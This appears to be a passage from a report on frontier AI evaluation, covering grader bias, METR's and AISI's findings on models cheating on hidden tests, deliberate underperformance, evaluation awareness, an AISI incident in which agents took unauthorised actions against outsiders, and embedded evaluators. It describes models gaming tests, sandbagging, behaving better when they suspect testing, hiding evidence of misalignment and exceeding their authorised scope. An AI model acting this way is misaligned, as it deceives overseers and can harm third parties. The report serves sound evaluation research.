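### When a developer's own model does the grading

Claude models did much of the grading in Bloom's tests and reviewed the transcripts in Anthropic's search for cyber incidents. One worry is that they favour Claude's outputs, since Dorner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models rated their own outputs more highly than those of other models. Anthropic tested for this by telling Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether the scores rose. *Section 4b*, which summarises another part of the Mythos Preview card, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points out of 10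 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

This is reassuring about favouritism, but the test can't detect a blind spot that the grader shares with the model it is grading. Suppose training has taught both models to present unfinished work as complete because users seem to like confident summaries. The grader may then accept such a summary, whichever company's model wrote it. An auditor with the same training may not test for the problem at all.

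Adding a second grader helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the earlier example, one grader missed five of the 100 bad transcripts. If a second grader also missed 5%, independently of the first, both would miss only about one bad transcript in 400. But if the second grader missed four of the same five transcripts, those four would still go undetected. If people checked everything that either grader flagged, false alarms would also rise from 198 to about 390, assuming the graders' errors were independent.

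A model from another company is more likely to make different mistakes, though it was probably trained on much of the same text. It may need its own grading instructions, since a prompt refined on Claude's mistakes won't necessarily suit it. Developers may be unwilling to send transcripts from an unreleased model to a competitor, but they can instead run an open-weight model on their own computers.

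If all the AI graders share a blind spot, people can find it only by reading transcripts that every grader passed. They should choose some of these at random and score them before seeing the graders' scores, which might influence their own. People also disagree with each other. Gupta and colleagues attribute some of the differences between human and AI scores to borderline behaviour that can be interpreted in more than one way, so two people should probably score the difficult cases.

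Outside testers could also write their own scenarios and choose their own auditor and grader, which would help reveal situations that the developer's auditor misses. METR's review of Opus 5.5 did not assess alignment, so it provides no such check on Anthropic's audit.

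## What if the model cheats or recognises the test?

A score is only useful if the model did the task as the task's designers intended, performed as well as it could and behaved as it normally would. Models don't always do so. They may cheat by taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or the designers overlooked, such as finding the answer to a coding task instead of writing the code. They may deliberately underperform on tasks they can do. They may also detect signs of a test and behave better than they would with a real customer. The invented examples below show how each problem distorts a score that software calculates without further checks.

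| Problem | What the model does | What the software records |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Solves 40 of 100 tasks and cheats on another 20 | 60% success |
| Deliberate underperformance | Could solve 40 of 100 tasks but fails 20 of them on purpose | 20% success |
| Behaving better under test | Misleads 4% of real customers but nobody when it suspects a test, as it does in half the scenarios | 2% misconduct |

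Evaluation awareness is the ability to recognise a test, and a model can use it in any of these ways. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model may even behave worse in a test because it believes its actions have no real consequences.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating largely spoiled METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon, one of METR's best-known measurements, is how long a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), along with access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model obtained information about the hidden tests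 that would score its work, and in another it obtained hidden code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated. It also calculated the results with those runs counted as successes and with them discarded.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
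| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. A small example shows why. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in five and fails in one. If the slope of METR's curve (b) is 1, the horizon is:

h = 16 × p / (1 − p)

If the cheating runs count as failures, the success rate p is 40% and the horizon is 10.7 hours. If they are excluded, p is 80% and the horizon is 64 hours. If they count as successes, p is 90% and the horizon is 144 hours. The formula divides by the failure rate, so a few runs can change the result greatly when a model rarely fails. The suite also has few tasks long enough to make a strong model fail, and METR considers 270 hours well beyond the range it can measure reliably.

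No way of scoring runs in which the model cheated is neutral. Counting them as failures understates the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them could leave METR with the easier tasks, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

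METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. All three depend on METR having found the cheating, because any case it missed counts as an honest success. METR also believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. A reader who saw only that number could conclude that OpenAI had made little progress.

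METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable, but it relied little on the test that should have provided independent evidence. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions in response, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

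### How much work does checking for cheating take?

GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case of a common problem. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat in its cyber tests without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says there were five models and gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI therefore thinks the details of a model's training matter as much as its general ability, so testers can't predict a new model's cheating rate from its benchmark scores.

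AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. This is slow because agents write so much. A transcript of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. AISI also uses an AI monitor, which labels whole runs and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had already identified. The monitor can still miss cases, as any grader model can, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as minimums.

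The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a similar tool and used it to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating that could have inflated the results.

Asking the model whether it cheated would be much cheaper, but it isn't reliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning wasn't enough to detect cheating either, because they often didn't mention it there. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

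Even with the whole transcript, reviewers have to decide what counts as cheating. If a task asks for a faster program, a model might store the answers to the inputs it expects. Programmers often do this legitimately, but here it could defeat the purpose of the test. AISI found that models often described their cheating as allowed, and says that some may have misunderstood the rules. Reviewers' decisions can affect the result as much as the model's performance does. In the earlier example, if reviewers accepted one of the five cheating runs as legitimate, the horizon would rise from 10.7 hours to 16. Evaluators should therefore write down the rule before they see the scores and have two people judge the borderline runs.

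Once reviewers find a loophole, an engineer has to close it, check that a legitimate solution still works and run the task again. A fair comparison may also require new runs for older models. If ten tasks need repairs and the evaluator has five models attempt each task six times, the repairs add 300 runs. Developers face the same problem with their own results. Anthropic, for example, corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, after finding that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways.

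Short testing windows leave little time for this work, and AISI warns that pressure to work quickly may prevent outside evaluators from doing the checks needed for a high-confidence result.

### How can testers detect deliberate underperformance?

Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot than cheating because a run that a model fails on purpose may look like any other failure, while a cheating run contains a suspicious action. Underperformance is also more dangerous in a test for weapons or hacking skills, because the developer may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

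If a model plans to fail a test on purpose, its reasoning may show the plan. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR, this review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and uncovered many cases of cheating. People could not have read that much reasoning in three weeks, so automation made the evaluation more rigorous as well as cheaper.

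The method works only if the model's reasoning is visible, readable and reasonably honest. METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, though this part of the evidence relied on the developer's word. Training is a particular concern, because a developer that penalises a model for suspicious reasoning may teach it to hide the reasoning rather than change its behaviour. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought.

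METR also studied when a model's written reasoning is informative. It gave models questions that they could not realistically answer without a clue, and checked whether an automated monitor could tell that they had used it. When a model had to reason at length to use the clue, the monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning. A simple shortcut needs little reasoning, which may explain why AISI often found no mention of cheating there. Missing just enough questions to stay below a safety threshold would probably take more reasoning. But a model can also underperform by giving a lazy answer, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect GPT-6 Astra holding back on safety research in 2026.

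In June 2026, Anthropic reported a light check of this kind on Claude Sonnet 5. Reviewers found no signs of underperformance that would have changed the dangerous-capability results. In the clearest case, a helpful-only version recognised a biology question as a likely test and considered giving a superficial answer, but decided to try harder. Anthropic also found Sonnet 5's reasoning somewhat less readable than that of other recent models, with some passages so compressed that they were hard to follow. If this trend continues, reviewing the reasoning will become less reliable.

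### How well can models recognise a test?

Li and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 0.50. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored highest in its family.

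| Company | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Li and colleagues also found two biases in earlier methods. One was that models judged real conversations differently depending on which model had written the replies. For example, every model in the comparison rated Claude Opus 4.5's replies as most like real use. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores on real transcripts and could change the ranking of models. To reduce this bias, Li and colleagues grouped real transcripts by conversation type and by the family of the model that wrote them, then adjusted each group's scores towards the scores the judging model gave its own family's transcripts. They gave the adjusted scores a weight of only 10% because some groups were too small for a reliable correction.

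The wording of the questions also affected measured awareness. Questions that suited one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than half of the 0.13 gap between the highest and lowest scores. Using one fixed set for every model could therefore easily rank them wrongly, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately.

The corrected method still doesn't show whether a model would think about being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how often models do this, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise it unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested.

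In its behavioural audit, Anthropic measures something closer to spontaneous awareness by counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. Sonnet 5 did so to a nontrivial degree in about 6% of roughly 2,900 transcripts, generally in the most extreme scenarios. This was substantially more often than earlier models did. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic reported significant unvoiced awareness in Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

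Anthropic therefore also used probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity associated with being tested or watched. It also asked Sonnet 5 after each conversation how likely the conversation was to have been a test. Both methods distinguished fully invented scenarios from real coding sessions, but they disagreed about more realistic scenarios. The probes could not tell real sessions apart from scenarios that Anthropic had built out of real sessions, while the model's ratings could not tell real sessions apart from invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment. Anthropic attributes part of the disagreement to the real sessions it used for comparison, which the two methods scored differently.

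Anthropic concluded that building scenarios from real sessions makes them more realistic. This is probably the best remedy available, but it is difficult for outsiders because the developer has the sessions, and someone has to select them and remove private information before sharing them. Some of the most serious situations may have no real session to copy. Researchers can also try to suppress a model's internal signs that it recognises a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers don't have.

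### Is the model better, or better at spotting tests?

Sonnet 5 scored better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of Anthropic's alignment measures, but it also voiced much more suspicion that it was being tested. Claude Opus 4.8 also improved on most measures, although Anthropic noted "some concerning hints" about its evaluation awareness. Results like these can be read in two ways.

The reassuring explanation is that training improved both the models' conduct and their general intelligence, and a more intelligent model is better at noticing when a scenario is artificial. Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion mostly in extreme scenarios, which a sensible person might also find unrealistic. Anthropic says evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

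The worrying explanation is that the models have learned to behave better when they suspect a test. If the third model in the opening table suspected that 75% of scenarios were tests, instead of 50%, its recorded misconduct would fall from 2% to 1%, even though it would still mislead 4% of real customers.

Comparing a model's behaviour with and without suspicion of a test doesn't establish that the suspicion caused any difference. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46% of runs across 24 test environments, against 5.12% for the earlier model o3. GPT-5's honesty was also correlated with its awareness of being tested. Apollo first took this as clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved well because it suspected a test, but later withdrew the claim. The correlation could also arise if, for instance, an obviously artificial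 scenario both aroused suspicion and gave the model less reason to deceive.

It can even be unclear whether a model's awareness of being tested has risen. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Opus 4.8 voiced more awareness of being tested than recent models on one measure, while data from Anthropic's Petri tool showed the opposite, and that Anthropic believed the first result.

A better test would run each scenario in several versions that differ only in how realistic they are. If misconduct rises as the scenario becomes more convincing, that supports the worrying explanation that the model behaves better when it suspects a test. This multiplies the number of runs, and people have to check that the versions differ only in realism. Until developers routinely do this, a better audit score is weaker evidence of improvement if the model also suspected more often that it was being tested.

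GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults included cheating and concealing misbehaviour, but METR found them reassuring about OpenAI's monitoring, because a company that notices and reports these faults would probably notice something worse. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more concerned that the model had learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

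METR's argument is persuasive up to a point. Catching clumsy misconduct shows that the monitoring works on clumsy misconduct, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a careful model. But taken too far, the argument would make every result alarming, since both many faults and few would count against a model. METR's answer is to look beyond the scores at how the developer trained and monitored the model. This requires deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-deployment test doesn't provide.

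### Why do tests now need isolation and supervision?

Testing a model for dangerous skills can itself cause harm. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI placed stricter controls on its test systems after the break-in at Hugging Face that it disclosed in July 2026, and that some of these controls will slow its research.

The UK AISI's incident happened later that month, in the cyber test where nine of Claude Mythos 5's runs affected outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers all 122 runs in that test, across seven models. In ten of them, those nine and one by GPT-5.6 Sol, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

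Some of the cost comes from responding to incidents like this one. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic during their general monitoring. Within an hour of the alert, the team had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off internal access to the most capable models and spent the following days reviewing every run, using automated scans and experts. Then it had to notify the people affected, audit past evaluations for similar behaviour and arrange an outside review.

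AISI is adding finer controls on network access, and staff must justify giving agents internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is also building monitoring that can block an action during a test. Software can do most of the monitoring, but someone has to be available to respond to alarms. Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock for a two-week evaluation would take 336 hours, or $33,600 at $100 an hour, excluding the monitor's computing costs.

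Faulty tasks add to the danger, so repairing them serves safety as well as accuracy. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible without exceeding the scope of the test. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks may make models more likely to break rules, although some agents did so even with correct instructions. It now makes extra checks that each task has a working solution.

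Isolation can also make a test less informative. Without the internet, an agent can't download tools that a real attacker would use, so it may score lower than it should. An unusually restricted network may make the test easier to recognise. Evaluators can supply approved tools and build copies of the services an agent would expect to find, but engineers have to maintain them. In an experiment that AISI reported in April 2026, an agent inside a sealed environment still identified the Institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

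Isolation may not improve as fast as models do. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter test environments, monitoring and earlier testing all help, but that it is hard to build a secure test environment for something much smarter than its builders. In the same article, Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, evaluators need to start testing before a model is finished, with secure systems and trained staff throughout development rather than for a few weeks before launch.

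## Can automated results alone support a release decision?

A developer about to release a model may have scores from thousands of automated runs and only a few days of expert testing. People who run and study evaluations disagree about how much the developer can rely on the automated scores.

### Where people disagree

One argument for relying mainly on automated tests is that expert red teaming can be rushed and uneven, as Clarke described. Automated tests can cover far more cases and give every model the same scenarios, which makes changes between versions easier to see. A developer can also run them throughout training instead of once before launch.

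Anthropic comes fairly close to this position in practice. It calls its automated behavioural audit the most comprehensive alignment test it runs, and the safety summary in its Opus 5.5 announcement opens with the audit's results. But it also brought in outside evaluators and acknowledged that its alignment testing still has limits.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the opposing case in *Declare and Justify*. They argue that evaluations depend on assumptions that developers often can't justify, for example that the testers have thought of every important threat, that the proxy tasks resemble the real danger and that elicitation was adequate. If a model fails all 100 tasks in a hacking test, software can report that result reliably. But to conclude that the model couldn't help a criminal shut down a hospital's records system, the developer has to make all three assumptions, and running the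 same tasks ten more times wouldn't support any of them.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions. That would also help with expert reviews, which depend on the same assumptions. Experts have an advantage, though, because they may notice a bad assumption partway through a test, for instance when a model keeps failing for a reason unrelated to hacking, and change the test.

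Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a similar distinction between two ways for outsiders to test a model that is still in training. They can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or they can test the model directly. Apollo considers direct testing strictly more useful because the evaluator can follow up on surprises. If a model hides a mistake in one scenario, the evaluator can check whether it still does so when it thinks its employer is watching. Apollo still urges developers to start running fixed tests right away because these require the least access.

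Others favour automation as an aid to experts, as Clarke does with ARES, the simulated red teamer. METR's staff used AI in a similar way when they worked inside Anthropic. They used most of the free tokens Anthropic supplied to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny. Apollo suggests that evaluators could assess training data they aren't allowed to see by writing instructions for a grader model that the developer runs on its own computers. The developer would return only the scores. Apollo doubts this would work without any access to the data, because evaluators would almost certainly need to read some of it to improve their instructions.

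Much of this disagreement arises because people are asking different questions. Automated tests are good at showing whether a new model is worse than the last one in ways that people already know how to test. A release decision also depends on what nobody has tested, and someone has to judge how much that matters. Even *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to good practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers defining objectives and choosing evaluations right after its introduction.

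### METR's four tests of Claude models

METR's 2026 work on Anthropic's models shows how much a conclusion can depend on evidence other than test scores. METR wanted to know whether each model could take over AI research or greatly speed it up, because a company whose models improve much faster has less time to find and fix their faults.

| Model | METR's report | Main evidence | Main limitation |
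|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 38 hard software tasks | Could not set an upper limit on ability |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Information from Anthropic | Few tests by METR itself |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Included five tasks run by METR | Not meant to verify any threshold |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | One task and information from Anthropic | Findings dated from 23 September |

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. The model generally beat an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. It did too well for the tasks to establish an upper limit, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

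METR still concluded that Mythos 5 could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It relied partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. In an open-ended research task, the model misjudged which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. These weaknesses wouldn't show up in a pass rate. METR's conclusion seems reasonable, but METR said it would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer to be more confident.

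METR got more information for the next model, Mythos 5.1. It based its assessment mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and what METR already knew about earlier models (METR, 2026). It ran only a few tests of its own, including one that required the model to do open-ended research and write a report. METR had ten business days of access, so it would have had to run about 21 benchmarks a day to reproduce Anthropic's scores.

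The disadvantage is that Anthropic ran those benchmarks and reported the results itself. Anthropic then wrote in its system card that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. This agreement adds less support than it seems to, because both conclusions relied on much of the same evidence. If Anthropic had made a mistake in running its benchmarks, METR could easily have repeated the error. METR's own tests and questions gave it some chance of noticing a mistake, but it couldn't check 212 scores with a few tasks.

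When METR evaluated Opus 5.5 three weeks later, it reused two tests from the Mythos 5.1 evaluation: the contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Reusing tests makes it easier to compare models, though it doesn't widen the range of skills tested.

METR's findings on Mythos 5.2 came from an early version of the model, almost seven weeks before its release. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. When Anthropic published these findings in November, METR directed readers to a newer assessment, for which it had seen far more of the company's internal information.

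### What did deeper access add?

Tests through an API can show how well a model does particular tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and by how much. The assessment came from the staff who worked inside Anthropic from August to October.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied on an index Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

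The raw material was therefore mostly automated test scores, but the scores couldn't show why progress had sped up. METR used the interviews and internal records to judge that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This matters because, in its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic considered whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. A simple way to separate AI's contribution is:

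pace due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (total pace − 1)

METR's central figures give 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, which is below two. The top of the interval gives 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.44, which is above two. Anthropic may calculate the effect differently, but the example shows that more benchmark runs wouldn't settle the question, because someone still has to judge how much of the speed-up to attribute to AI.

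Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also wrote that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false. But METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

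METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). An outside tester with only API access could not have seen the private figures behind this disagreement.

The public couldn't see most of the evidence either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. But METR also said that much of this material could be interpreted in more than one way, and readers have no way to choose between the interpretations.

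News coverage also left out some of the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's estimate was limited to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure best.

### Why Apollo wants to start during training

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for slowing development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give the evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September.

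Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is too late, because the model could do serious harm while the company is still using it internally, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo adds that the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have prevented it.

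A model could also learn during training to pursue a goal that its developer doesn't want and to conceal it. Apollo argues that testers could still catch the final version if it made an obvious mistake or if they could understand its reasoning. If it was careful and its reasoning was hard to understand, they might have to look at earlier versions, which could have been less careful.

Apollo admits it is very uncertain about this. Nobody has yet seen a model develop this kind of sustained, covert scheming in ordinary use, and it isn't clear how to test for it even with perfect access. Apollo also plans to do such assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them. But even if scheming is unlikely, checking both halfway through training and at the end is a sensible precaution if a hidden goal would be much easier to find at the halfway point.

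Evaluators can also learn from the developer's decisions. If a developer sees alarming reasoning during training, it might fix the cause, or it might train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. After several rounds of such training, the model may score well because it has learned to hide evidence of the problem. Apollo therefore wants developers to record what they saw at each point and what they changed in response. An automated test of the finished model can't recover that history.

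METR recommends a similar shift. Its proposal for assessing the risk of losing control of AI covers incidents inside the company, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research. The part on incidents also covers whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

### What did OpenAI agree to?

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings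 of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each organisation some of the resources that OpenAI researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs, while an evaluator with employee-level access could follow any lead. For example, if METR suspected that a problem had started in an earlier training run, it might have to ask for more access.

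The rules on publication are another concern. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would need to find this in the records or get OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI still has a lot of control, though less than in June, when its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

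AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, sets a stricter standard. It calls for the same access as highly privileged employees, several evaluators with different expertise, and direct communication with the company's board. Under these conditions, companies could redact findings only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy. They could not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.

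The letter also says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire may not fully meet this standard. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but that work provides weaker independent evidence than an assessment written mainly for the public.

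Staffing may matter as much as formal independence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Apollo's six people have to cover training, testing and internal use at one of the largest AI companies. They will need AI to search most of the records, so even an evaluator with excellent access will depend on how reliable those searches are.

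### Does access replace testing or add to the bill?

Six people working for four months comes to about 104 person-weeks, almost four times the labour METR put into its assessment at Anthropic. At a deliberately high $500,000 a year per evaluator, Apollo's team would cost about $1 million in salaries. That doesn't include computing, which OpenAI supplies, or the time of OpenAI's own staff.

An embedded evaluator can save some work by inspecting the developer's benchmark results, including the transcripts, instead of running every test again. They can also search the training data for leaked test answers, which outsiders can only infer from suspicious scores. But internal records can't show them whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory or whether a new filter would stop a skilled attacker. Somebody still has to run those tests, and reading the records is extra work.

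Protecting secrets adds to the cost. Apollo distinguishes between information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and information that someone could pass on in a sentence, such as a new training method. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy. Those controls don't stop an evaluator from remembering a training method, so the developer relies on confidentiality agreements, which limit what evaluators can publish.

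Access is therefore likely to raise the total cost of evaluation, at least at first. It may still save time, which is often scarcer than money. Testing the final version can delay a release, but evaluators who had already assessed the model during training would need to check only what had changed since. Apollo doubts that developers would recover the cost by finding bugs sooner, since they already look hard for faults that hurt their products. The better reason to pay is that outside evaluators look for problems that developers have less incentive to find.

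### Do evaluations change decisions?

The clearest recent example of test results stopping a release comes from OpenAI. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

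This shows that poor alignment results can outweigh the commercial pressure to release. It doesn't show that automated results were enough by themselves, because OpenAI's staff had to decide what the results meant and how bad they had to be to stop a release. Automated results are better grounds for stopping a release than for approving one, because the asymmetry between high and low scores applies here too. A developer can reasonably hold back a model because of one serious failure, even without knowing how it would have done on other tests, but needs some confidence about all of them to release it.

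METR's assessment of Anthropic had a less obvious effect. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after METR published the assessment. In the system card, Anthropic did not treat the model as having crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research, and Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate. But on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

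Anthropic's stated reasons don't establish that METR's work changed the company's mind, though the timing suggests it may have. A company could make an outside report's influence easier to judge by writing down its provisional decision before it receives the report, then publishing what it changed afterwards and why. Evaluators could also state in advance which findings they think should delay a release.

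### Who should pay?

METR doesn't accept payment from developers, which removes one reason to please them, but it still depends on them for access and tokens. A company that supplies the tokens has considerable influence over how thorough the evaluation can be, even if it never comments on the findings. Donors could buy the tokens instead, but their funding would then limit how many models METR could assess.

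The strongest case is for developers to pay, since they profit from the models and create the need for the tests. But they may choose evaluators who are easy to satisfy. The open letter would forbid payments that depend on the findings, but a fixed fee doesn't entirely solve the problem, because an evaluator may hope for another contract. The letter therefore also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Developers could provide this by paying into a common fund, with an independent body choosing the evaluators and setting their budgets. Governments could also pay for evaluations directly, as the UK does through AISI, though taxpayers would then bear a cost that the companies could easily afford.

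Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company that releases a model every couple of months could release six between audits, so a yearly audit can't replace testing before each release. It would be more useful for checking whether the company ran the tests it promised, reported them accurately and acted on the results.
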